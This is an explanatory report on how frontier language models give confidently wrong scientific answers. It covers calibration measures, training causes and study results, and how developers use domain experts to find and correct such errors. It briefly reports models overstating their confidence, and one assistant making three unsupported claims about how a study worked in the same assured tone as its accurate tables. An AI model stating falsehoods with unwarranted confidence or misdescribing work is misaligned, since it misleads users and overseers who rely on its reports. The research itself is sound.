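# Using domain experts to find and correct confident scientific errors in frontier language models

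## What a high-confidence scientific error is

A high-confidence scientific error is a wrong answer to a scientific question that a language model gives with high stated confidence, repeats consistently, or expresses without any sign of doubt. A language model is a computer program that learns statistical patterns from a large body of text and uses them to write replies. Frontier models are the most capable language models at any given time, and they currently come from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many people who ask these models scientific questions cannot check the replies, so they judge them by how confident they sound. AI developers and researchers therefore ask domain experts, people with research or professional training in the relevant field, to find these errors, explain them and supply material for correcting the model.

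### A physics test that measured the wrong property

In 2025 the physicist Steve Hsu published an article on quantum mechanics in *Physics Letters B* whose main idea came from OpenAI's GPT-5. Standard quantum mechanics is linear, meaning that a system's Hamiltonian, the rule for how it changes over time, does not depend on the system's state. GPT-5 proposed a mathematical test for whether nonlinear versions, which drop this restriction, are compatible with relativity. Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, showed that the test measures something else.

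The test is whether the order matters when one advances the state at two points too far apart for light to pass between them. Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, compared three linear Hamiltonians with three nonlinear counterparts. In each trio, the one containing only local quantities passed and the two that link distant points failed, so the outcome depended on locality, not linearity. The nonlinear version that passed, which Steven Weinberg proposed in 1989, nevertheless conflicts with relativity, as the physicists Gisin and Polchinski had shown 35 years before.

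Oppenheim noticed that entanglement plays no part in GPT-5's analysis. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one of two entangled particles whose spins always come out opposite. In Weinberg's version, Bob's Hamiltonian depends on the expected average spin of his particle, which is zero before anyone measures. If Alice measures "up", Bob's particle must be "down", the average becomes −1, and Bob's Hamiltonian changes at once, however far away he is. A test that leaves out entanglement cannot detect this. A lay reader would see orderly equations and the name of a peer-reviewed journal. Hsu's article conceded that the test was not sufficient, but in Oppenheim's view it misidentified what was missing.

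Three other models, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, missed the flaw when asked to review the article and recognised it only after explicit prompting. Hsu already uses a second model to check the first one's ideas, according to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, and he warns that even experts can miss an AI's mistakes. Opinions of the article differ. In *AI's First Physics Paper*, a physicist accepted that it had problems but found the central idea neat, and would have been impressed to get it from a graduate student.

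Newer models still make mistakes that only a specialist would notice. A widely shared post in November 2026 described using Claude Opus 5.5 to identify 872 "major errors" in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that the computational astrophysicist Paul Torrey checked a few of them. The first alleged error on the list was that a paper overstated how well simulations match observations. Torrey judged the paper's wording generous but supported by evidence. The model's "correct" version relied on a single calibration that the field generally avoids because individual calibrations are known to be uncertain. Torrey checked too few items to estimate what share of the 872 are false alarms, but a reader without working knowledge of the field would have had no reason to doubt this one.

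### Four things called confidence

Researchers use the word "confidence" for four different measurements, and the same answer can come out high on one and low on another.

Stated confidence is the probability of being right that a model reports when asked, as in "I am 95% sure". It is the easiest measure of confidence to collect and often the least informative. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) analysed 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from models that anyone can download. The models kept reporting a few numbers, mostly high ones. In models tuned to follow instructions, these numbers were not meaningfully related to whether the answer was right. They were somewhat more informative in models that work through a problem at length before answering, most clearly OpenAI's gpt-oss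 family.

A model also computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can read off the probability of "A", "B", "C" or "D". Confidence in a longer answer is harder to measure because the probability of a true statement is split among its many good wordings. Multiplying hundreds of token probabilities also gives a figure near zero whether the answer is right or wrong, a problem Müller and colleagues had with one of the methods they tried.

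To measure agreement across repeated samples, a researcher asks the model the same question, say, ten times, with some randomness in the choice of each token, and records how often the same answer comes back. Of the methods that Müller and colleagues compared on long answers, this one tracked accuracy best. Ten samples take ten times as much computing as one, and a person or program has to decide when two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

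Tone is the confidence expressed in an answer's wording, and it is the only sign of confidence that most users see. An answer can hedge with "might" or "I think", or it can state the matter flatly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on general and specialist factual questions and found no hedge in 75.3% of the wrong answers. Nearly all of these were plain statements, worded much as a correct answer would be, and very few contained a word like "definitely".

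### Why the same wrong answer comes back

Asking a model the same question several times can catch an answer that came up by chance, but not an error the model makes consistently. Every sample comes from the same set of probabilities, so if training has left nearly all the probability on a wrong answer, ten samples will probably all give that answer. The MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* likewise explains that repetition measures a model's confidence in its own answer, which can be high even when the answer is wrong.

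Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) defined these cases strictly in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's most probable answer to a question, sampled 15 more with some randomness, and counted a self-consistent error if all 16 answers meant the same thing and were wrong. They counted these errors in two families of models, ranging from about one billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while self-consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common. A standard detector that relies on disagreement between samples did roughly no better than chance on self-consistent errors, and sometimes worse.

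This fits with how well agreement performed in Müller's comparison. Most wrong answers differ from one another, so agreement is a fair guide to correctness on average. But software that looks only for disagreement will miss the wrong answers that agree.

A different model can sometimes expose these errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. But this check isn't always reliable, because in the GPT-5 case models from three companies all failed to reject the flawed test. Those models were reviewing a finished argument, though, and it may be harder to disagree with one than to reach a different answer from scratch.

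### Measuring the gap: calibration

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence, just as it should rain on about 80% of the days for which a weather forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so a single answer cannot be well or badly calibrated.

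To put a number on it, researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here N is the total number of answers, n_b is the number in group b, and the other two terms are the share of right answers and the average confidence in that group. Zero is a perfect score. The Brier score works on single answers:

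Brier score = average of (q − y)²

where q is the confidence in an answer, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, all at 95% stated confidence, and 70 are right. The 30 wrong answers are all high-confidence errors. Because every answer has the same stated confidence, they form one group, and the expected calibration error is |0.70 − 0.95| = 0.25. Each right answer adds (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 to the Brier total and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average Brier score is about 0.27.

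If the model instead states 70% on every answer, the expected calibration error falls to zero, but the same 30 answers are wrong and nothing distinguishes them from the other 70. The Brier score improves only to 0.21. If the model could state 95% on the right answers and 5% on the wrong ones, the Brier score would drop to 0.0025, but the expected calibration error would rise slightly to 0.05. A model can therefore have a low calibration error even when its stated confidence is useless for judging any single answer. Müller and colleagues found in real data that when a model is nearly always very confident, the expected calibration error mostly reflects the model's overall accuracy. They recommend also looking at a plot of accuracy against confidence.

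### How training produces these errors

Developers first pretrain the model on a huge collection of text. The model predicts each next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. After a vast number of adjustments, it can continue almost any text fluently. Developers then turn it into an assistant through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from an automatic check against a known answer or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what human raters prefer.

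Pretraining teaches a model to reproduce what its training text contains, whether true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, list this among the causes of hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods produced by a model. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes an extreme case, a model built on fringe physics papers. One test question concerned the fine-structure constant, and an expert's own answer was that nobody knows yet. The fringe model answered "yes", and both expert markers gave it 1 out of 10. ChatGPT 5.1 answered that the matter was still unexplained, and the markers gave it 6 and 10.

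Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors even if all its training text is true. They show that writing only valid statements is at least as hard as sorting valid statements from invalid ones, and that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the rate of sorting mistakes. Sorting is easy when facts follow a pattern, as in spelling, but birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The same plausibly applies to isolated scientific details, such as a value reported in a single paper. However, this argument does not explain GPT-5's physics test, because Gisin's and Polchinski's papers are highly cited and the model could have learned from them.

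Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual grading discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, compares two OpenAI models on a set of short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong, yet it ranked slightly above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though GPT-5-mini declined often and made far fewer errors.

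Human raters also encourage overconfidence. They often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and a reward model trained on their choices learns to favor the same answers, as *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions, the model's probabilities matched its accuracy well after pretraining but much less well after the later stages. The comparison covers all of the later training together, so it does not show how much of the decline came from raters' preferences.

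### The review loop

Work with domain experts on these errors runs through five steps.

1. **Find.** Experts put questions from their own field to the model and look for wrong answers that carry no warning. Anthropic, for instance, has advertised fellowships for scientists whose tasks include finding where its models are "confidently wrong".
2. **Judge.** A reviewer, the expert who checks a given answer, decides whether it is wrong and identifies the fault: a false fact, a bad step, or a sound calculation that answers a different question.
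3. **Settle.** Someone fixes the reference answer, the one that will count as correct in grading or training. This needs care, because the mistake may lie in the question or the answer key. When physicists re-examined 250 supposedly wrong answers on physics tests, only 12 were genuine physics errors by the model, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026).
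4. **Correct.** The expert explains the fault to the model in conversation, or developers train the model on the expert's material. A conversation can be enough for the problem at hand. Aaronson (2025), in *The QMA Singularity*, describes telling GPT-5 why a confident answer about matrices was wrong, and getting an idea that worked within half an hour.
5. **Test.** Developers put new questions to the corrected model, ones they kept out of its training, to see whether anything changed beyond the cases the experts had already seen.

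A correction can either make the model's answer right or lower its confidence, so that a model that still cannot answer reports 30% confidence instead of 95%, or replies that it does not know. Making the answer right is the obvious goal when the model misunderstands a theory, but lowering its confidence may be the only option when the error is a detail it has no means of working out.

Lowering a model's confidence can also lose correct answers. Kalai and colleagues had four frontier models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and abstain when the two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. The procedure has no effect on a wrong answer that the model gives both times.

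## How often current models are confidently wrong in science

How often models are confidently wrong in science depends on the type of question. The better recent models make few confident errors on exam questions with settled answers, and some are less confident than they should be. But on questions at the edge of what scientists know, models can be wrong four times out of five and still report high confidence. The studies below rely mainly on stated confidence, because AI companies rarely let outsiders see the token probabilities of their best models.

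### Questions nobody could look up

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models to predict the results of real experiments. Specialists wrote 405 questions based on physics, chemistry and biology papers that came out after March 2025, too late to be in the models' training data. Each question describes an experiment. About 40% are multiple choice, and the rest require a number or a written prediction. The researchers switched off web search so that the models could not find the papers.

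The models included the small Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their accuracy ranged from 14% to 26%. A separate group of experts, about three quarters of whom had doctorates, answered questions close to their own specialisms and got about 20% right, which is similar to the models' accuracy.

Experts were better than the models at judging which of their own predictions to trust. Both rated each prediction from 1 to 5 for confidence and for feasibility, meaning how far one could work out the result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the results they rated least predictable and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. They averaged 20% overall, so at most a quarter of their answers can have been in the most predictable group. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave, and on average 43.6%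 of their wrong answers came with a confidence of 4 or 5. Their confidence therefore failed to separate right answers from wrong ones, but the ratings are not probabilities, so one can't calculate from them exactly how overconfident the models were.

The models were also more accurate on questions whose outcomes experts rated as feasible to predict. The experts' ratings were therefore a better guide to whether a model's answer was correct than the model's own confidence. When the researchers gave the models relevant background selected by experts, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and confidence hardly changed.

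Research mathematics allows a more exact comparison, because a model can give a probability and a computer can check the proof. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra on geometric analysis, a field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. In August 2026 the model listed 100 unsolved problems with its estimated probability of settling each, all at least 50%. It then worked on them until 1 September, with web search, computing tools and parallel copies of itself. The researchers excluded 8 problems that were already solved when the model gave its probabilities, and 5 whose wording left the intended question unclear.

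On the other 87 problems, the average stated probability was 0.617, or about 54 expected solutions. The model solved 9, a rate of 0.103.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (4.8%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5.3%) |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (17.6%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (37.5%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

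The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that assigning 50% to every problem would have produced. The probabilities were still useful for ranking. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, compared with 5 of the other 70. When its estimate was high, the model had often mistaken a plausible first step for most of a proof. The problem to which it gave 90%, for example, reduced to a set of inequalities that it could not establish.

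These probabilities were forecasts of whether an attempt would succeed. Of the 78 problems the model failed to solve, 75 have no claimed solution in the final record, and outside work settled the other 3. A mathematician who trusted the forecasts would have wasted time but not received 78 false proofs. The study is strong evidence that the model overestimates its ability at the research frontier, but weaker evidence about how often it presents a false result as true.

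### Questions with known answers

On ordinary science questions, models can instead be underconfident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025 several sets of questions and asked for a probability with each answer. Across all the sets, the models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. But on SciQ, a set of about 1,000 multiple-choice science questions, every model was underconfident except the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, which was overconfident. OpenAI's o3, for example, got 98% right with an average confidence of 83%.

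An average can hide individual confident errors, so it helps to count them directly. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) counts them in models' answers to 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Its "unsafe confident error rate" is the share of all answers that are wrong and have a stated confidence above 80%. The rate was 3.4% for GPT-5 and 18.0% for the older GPT-4o, although their accuracy was fairly similar, at 83% and 78%. About one in five of GPT-5's wrong answers was a confident error, compared with about five in six of GPT-4o's. Mistral-7B, a small open model, got half the questions wrong and was highly confident on nearly all of them.

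The researchers also added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be missing. The warnings barely changed GPT-5's confidence, even when they included an instruction to answer cautiously. That may be reasonable, since the questions had not changed and every model's accuracy stayed about the same.

The best models may already be about as well calibrated as a person on some tests. In July 2026, *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, exact words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than a human tester's 0.105. Five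 of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

The comparison with people is weak, however, because it rests on one volunteer, who had internet access but only a minute per question, and the gap of 0.002 is too small to mean much. The Brier score also depends on both accuracy and calibration, so a model can make up for poor calibration by answering more questions correctly. The questions also cover few of the things a scientist would ask about.

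### Does longer reasoning help?

Users can often choose how long a reasoning model works on a problem before it answers. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that whether longer reasoning helps a model notice its mistakes depends on whether it also leads to more right answers.

Researchers tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, and varied the amount of reasoning for two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, moving from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and reduced the expected calibration error by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy rose only a little and calibration got worse. On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, more reasoning made the models more confident in their wrong answers.

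One GPQA question asks for the products of two chemical rearrangements. o3-mini chose the wrong product for both and reported 95% confidence. In a fresh session, the researchers showed it the reasoning and asked for its confidence in the answer, and it again reported 95%. When they told it to look for flaws, it identified several skipped steps in the mechanism but still reported 75% confidence. Across the harder tests, asking for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

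These models are nearly two years old, and it is unclear how far the pattern holds for their successors. In *Confidence Bench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

### Newer models on other tasks

Results for models from the second half of 2026 come largely from outside science. They show large differences between companies' models.

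*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, September 2026) reports a test in which models answered 41 questions by searching folders of invented finance and insurance documents. Each model answered every question three times and rated its confidence from 0 to 100. When the folder held only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated every answer at 90 or above, with an average of 98.5, but only 83% of its answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 rated most of its answers at 90 or above, and 95% of those were right, so its confidence in that range was well calibrated. Of the 20 answers it rated between 80 and 89, only 65% were right.

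When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folders, 72% of the wrong answers from six companies' models had a stated confidence of 80 or more. But the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as "$8.4M" where it expected "$8.4 million". Such grading errors make a model look more overconfident than it is, and under a provisional regrading the 72% figure fell to about 50%.

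Two later studies include models released since September. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), models tried to name the author of a story, paper, online comment or review. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of its answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 0.4%. The rate was 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and a little over 3% for two Gemini 4 models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was 43% confident on average but right only 5% of the time. Opus 5.5 was right only 17% of the time, but its average confidence was also low, at 15%, so it made few confident errors.

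*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports less favourable results for two other new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. When they judged whether texts contained hallucinations, their average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 16 and 18 percentage points. On one type of hallucination, Luna was right less than half the time even when it reported confidence as high as 95%. This matters for scientific review because developers often use one model to check another. Neither study shows how these models would do on science questions, since a model's calibration can vary greatly between tasks.

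### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from difficulty. Michael and colleagues isolated its effect by asking models to guess the age at which an American of a given sex and minimum age would die, and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a certain number of years of the actual age. They calculated the true probability from official life tables. For guesses within one year, the models' average estimate was 34.2%, while the true figure was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, the average estimate was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. The models adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the question, but by too little, so they were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Psychologists have long found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It would explain why models can look underconfident on SciQ and far too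 confident on open conjectures.

The choice of questions also affects these results. SimpleQA includes only questions that GPT-4 answered incorrectly at least once. This makes it useful for studying errors, but a model's error rate on it is a poor guide to its error rate on factual questions in general. In Khaitan and colleagues' study, the model picked its own problems and kept only those where it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. A problem was more likely to make the list if the model had overestimated its chances, so the list probably exaggerates the model's usual overconfidence. Selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 62% and 10%, though.

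The answer format also affects how often models are wrong. When Sehwag and colleagues rewrote their multiple-choice questions so that models had to produce their own answers, accuracy fell for nearly every model family. Multiple-choice tests therefore probably understate how often a model would be wrong in a normal conversation, where it isn't given options to choose from.

A list of options can also mislead a model if the right one is missing. When Tahermazandarani and colleagues replaced the correct answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time, and its rate of confident errors rose from 3.4% to 18.6%. GPT-4o chose it twice as often, but its rate of confident errors rose from 18.0% to 42.8% because it was more confident in its wrong answers than GPT-5 was. Some of the models' apparent failure to abstain may reflect the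 wording of the new option. The questions still contained all their clinical details, so "none of the above" would have described the situation better.

Finally, the studies cover models of very different ages. On logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4o got 36% right with 86% confidence, while o3 got 97% right with 82% confidence. Accuracy rose sharply while confidence hardly changed. Higher accuracy can remove overconfidence on a test without making the model better at recognising its own limits, and the problem may return on harder questions. Newer models are also not always better calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score in the *Confidence Bench* comparison, 0.367, behind older Google models.

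### The rate in everyday scientific work

None of these studies measured how often scientists receive confident wrong answers in their normal work. That would require a representative sample of the questions scientists ask and an established correct answer to each.

The mix of questions alone could change the overall rate of confident errors severalfold. GPT-5 made confident errors on 3.4% of the medical exam questions. In the experiment-prediction test, models were wrong on about 80% of questions and gave high confidence on 43.6% of those wrong answers, so roughly 35% of all their answers were confident errors. If one in ten of a scientist's questions resembled the second test and the rest resembled the first, the overall rate would be about 7%. If half did, it would be about 19%. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from different models and different confidence scales.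 A real estimate would also need the mix of questions scientists ask, which nobody has published.

Normal use differs from these tests in other ways. Scientists often let a model search the web, which should help with published facts. They also usually have to judge the model's confidence from the answer's tone alone, and a model that would report 60% confidence if asked may state the same answer without hedging.

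Long answers can also mix true and false claims. When Sánchez used Fable 5 as an assistant while preparing his audit, it gave him accurate tables of his results and three unsupported claims about how the study worked, all in much the same tone. He noticed the unsupported claims because he had designed the study. A single confidence figure for the whole reply would not have shown him which parts to check. This is only one case, though it involved the model that did well in his calibration test.

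## Choosing the reviewers and the answers they check

To catch errors across science as Sánchez did in his audit, developers need experts in each field, who have time to check only a small share of what a model writes. Review organisers must therefore choose which scientists to bring in and which answers to show them.

### Ways to bring scientists in

An AI company can hire scientists for a few months. Anthropic scheduled its STEM Fellows Program for 15 June to 15 September 2026, full time at its San Francisco office, with a stipend of about $3,800 a week. Applicants needed a finished or in-progress PhD in a scientific or technical field, or equivalent research experience. They did not need a background in machine learning. They had to complete a technical assessment and a take-home exercise, then discuss possible projects with a mentor.

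The posting asks fellows to design tests of whether models can plan experiments, interpret data and reason about mechanisms, and to look systematically for "where they're confidently wrong". Fellows also find or create data to fill the gaps. In one suggested project, the same materials scientist who notices that Claude struggles with phase stability (which form of a material is stable under given conditions) also builds a set of prediction tasks to address it.

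A mass event trades that depth for breadth. On 28 February 2025 the US Department of Energy held its 1,000 Scientist AI Jam at nine national laboratories. OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"* reports about 1,500 scientists, more than 4,000 research questions and more than 20,000 prompts. The scientists tested reasoning models from OpenAI and Anthropic on problems from their own research. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory admitted only employees of the national laboratories and scheduled five and a half hours for working with the models and one hour for writing up the analysis.

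*It's Time to Jam*, by Plata and Yazak, describes how some participants at Brookhaven National Laboratory spent the day. Paul Baity asked for code to simulate quasiparticles, disturbances in a material that behave like particles. He had picked a hard task whose result he could check. The model first gave the particle the wrong spin, and then couldn't work out which files should use the new definition. Baity got working code after troubleshooting for most of the day. His colleague Chuntian Cao chose an unsolved problem about how water scatters X-rays. She could check the model's values for single atoms against databases, but the main question had no known answer. Problems like Baity's are much more useful for finding errors, though they may be less like real research than Cao's.

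Argonne National Laboratory developed its own method, EAIRA, to evaluate models as research assistants (Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues, 2025). It combines multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions, "lab-style" experiments and "field-style" experiments. Field-style experiments collect what many researchers ask a model in their own work, as the AI Jam did. In a lab-style experiment, a domain expert supplies a research problem and drafts the prompts, while an AI specialist helps to word them and asks for clarification when the model's reply is weak. They record everything, and the domain expert writes an analysis.

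In *Evaluation of AI Model Scientific Skills*, Cappello, Getty and colleagues (2026) worked with David Keyes, an applied mathematician, on one of these experiments, which concerned air flowing through a wind tunnel at close to the speed of sound. Such a flow can contain a shock, an abrupt change in speed and density, and many numerical methods produce false oscillations around it. Upwinding remedies this by taking account of the direction in which information travels through the flow. In 2024, no model proposed upwinding when first asked how to solve the problem, and GPT-4 Turbo suggested a change that would have made the oscillations worse. When told to use upwinding, GPT-4o applied it to the velocity potential instead of the density. A reviewer who checked only for the name of the method could have missed this mistake.

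The laboratory repeated the experiment in 2025 with o1-pro and Claude 3.7. The expert assessment was that the new answers were good work for a doctoral student and showed a fair grasp of the literature, but neither model's program would have handled the shock correctly. A reviewer needs to have solved this kind of problem to see both how much the answers had improved and why they would still fail.

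Developers also buy expert work from companies such as Mercor, Surge AI and Scale AI, which recruit specialists as contractors for tasks such as writing questions, comparing answers and explaining errors. A developer can use these firms to reach experts in many fields without hiring them directly. Pay and screening vary from project to project, so a developer can't infer much about who checked a particular answer from the firm's name.

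Reviewers on remote contracts can ask a chatbot to write their assessments. The developer then gets a model's judgement instead of the expert judgement it paid for, and that model may miss the same errors as the one under review. Checking credentials at recruitment does not prevent this, but a developer can include some answers whose faults it already knows, send some of the work to a second reviewer, and ask reviewers to explain their reasoning in a live conversation.

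### What each arrangement buys

| Arrangement | Depth | Breadth | Independence | Confidentiality | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house fellowship | Months on one project | Few fields at a time | Low: the developer pays and supervises | High: fellows work in the developer's offices | About $95 per hour in stipend |
| Mass event | One day per scientist | Very wide | Moderate: laboratories employ the reviewers, but developers train them | Limited: problems go to commercial models | About 40 minutes of expert time per assessed answer |
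| Lab-style experiment | About six hours on one problem | Narrow | Fairly high: the laboratory picks problems and models | The laboratory decides what to submit | About 25 minutes of expert time per prompt |
| Contract firm | Depends on the task | Wide | Low: the developer is the customer | Depends on contracts and security | Depends on the rate and the time allowed |

These figures are rough estimates. The fellowship figure assumes a 40-hour week, and the stipend for the full 13 weeks is about $50,000 per fellow. For the AI Jam, Cappello and colleagues count more than 15,000 assessed responses to more than 2,800 problems, somewhat below OpenAI's totals. If all 1,500 scientists followed Berkeley's timetable, they spent 9,750 hours, or 39 minutes per assessed response. In the lab-style experiments, two people each spent more than 25 hours on more than 125 prompts, or about 12 minutes per prompt.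 That excludes the written analysis, but many prompts went to several models, so the 12 minutes often covered several responses.

At the fellows' hourly rate, the expert time would cost about $62 per answer at the AI Jam and $38 per prompt in the lab-style experiments, so a mass event is not obviously cheaper per answer. The scientists at the Jam spent part of the day learning the tools and framing problems, and they were trying to get work done as well as assess the models. The event was still cheap for the AI companies, because the laboratories employed the reviewers.

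Reviewers also vary in how independent they are of the company whose model they check. OpenAI had staff in the rooms during the AI Jam, and both companies offered training beforehand. This probably helped scientists get better answers, but the results may not match what a scientist would get alone. Fellows work under even closer supervision, and the company whose model they criticise decides what happens to their findings.

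Confidentiality can matter more than any of this when the subject is sensitive. In April 2024, Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, began evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. Reviewers there can ask questions they could never put to a public chatbot, but outside scientists can't check the conclusions.

### Published results

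Anthropic does not appear to have published results from its fellowship yet. The AI Jam's organisers promised a follow-up report, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Researchers Put Frontier AI Models Through Paces to See What Sticks* (2025). Cappello and colleagues have since released some results in tutorial slides, which show average scores for different skills across all the answers.

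These scores came from a language model that graded each response from 1 to 5, not from the scientists who had posed the problems. The results held up when the researchers replaced GPT-4o with o1 as the judge. This is only mildly reassuring because OpenAI made both judges and many of the models at the event, and related models may overlook the same mistakes. Average scores also don't show how many answers were confidently wrong. The scientists' own assessments would be better evidence of that.

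Argonne has published more about its lab-style experiments, including each model's grade on each part of the wind-tunnel problem. It acknowledges that the grades are subjective, and developers have long since replaced the models, but the grades are still a useful record of the kinds of mistakes an expert looked for.

Outside these programmes, Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, reports on thousands of scientists' ratings of hypotheses from 26 AI systems. Scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and senior social scientists were the harshest critics. A developer who recruits reviewers from one school of thought or one career stage may therefore get skewed judgements. This bias may be weaker when reviewers check for factual errors, because new hypotheses have no settled answer and ratings of them partly reflect taste.

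### Picking the answers

Suppose a model has given 1,000 answers, 50 of which are high-confidence errors, and the reviewers have time to check 100. If they pick answers at random, they will find about 5 of the errors (100 × 50/1,000).

Random sampling finds only about five errors in 100 expert checks, but it gives an unbiased estimate of how common the errors are. The estimate is rough because the reviewers will usually find between 1 and 9 errors by chance, so their estimate of the total could be from 10 to 90. They would need a larger sample to tell whether a new version of the model is slightly better than the old one.

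A disagreement filter helps reviewers find more errors with the same effort. The organisers put the same 1,000 questions to other models and flag the answers on which the models differ. Suppose the filter flags 100 answers, including 30 of the 50 errors. By checking those 100, the reviewers find six times as many errors as they would expect to find in a random sample of the same size. But the filter misses the other 20 errors, because all the models give the same wrong answer.

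Those 20 deserve attention because a user who asks a second model for confirmation will get the same wrong answer. The actual number depends on the models, but after the shared failure over GPT-5's physics test, the organisers can't assume that the unflagged answers are correct.

They also can't report an error rate of 30%, because they chose the 100 answers for looking suspicious. If they can review 100 more answers, they can draw them at random from the 900 unflagged ones. They should find about 2 of the 20 remaining errors. Each answer in this sample represents 9 unflagged answers, so the estimated total is 30 + 2 × 9 = 48, close to the true 50. The estimate still depends on chance, since finding no errors in the extra sample would give 30 and finding 5 would give 75. But the reviewers would have plenty of errors to correct and a reasonable estimate of how many they had missed.

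Reviewers could also check only answers with high stated confidence. This skips errors that already come with a warning to the user, so every error found is a serious one. It saves little time if nearly all the answers have high stated confidence. If 800 of the 1,000 answers have a stated confidence of at least 90%, and all 50 errors are among them, 100 random checks of those 800 will find about 6 errors, compared with about 5 if the checks are drawn from all 1,000. The filter also misses answers that sound certain but have a lower stated confidence.

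Experts can also write questions intended to make the model fail. Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert-written questions, kept only those that leading models had failed. This approach finds errors quickly and lets specialists test a suspected weakness directly. But as with SimpleQA, the resulting error rate is a poor guide to the error rate in ordinary use, and a question written to make one model fail may be easy for the next.

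The kinds of questions the experts ask also matter. For *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) collected 188 questions that scientists had written about their own papers. Only 9 were simple checks of fact. The largest groups were requests to evaluate the research critically (29 questions) and requests to explain and improve its methods (28). Some scientists deliberately tried to trick the model. One wrote misleading questions to see whether the model would go along with them, and another combined easy and very hard parts in the same question.

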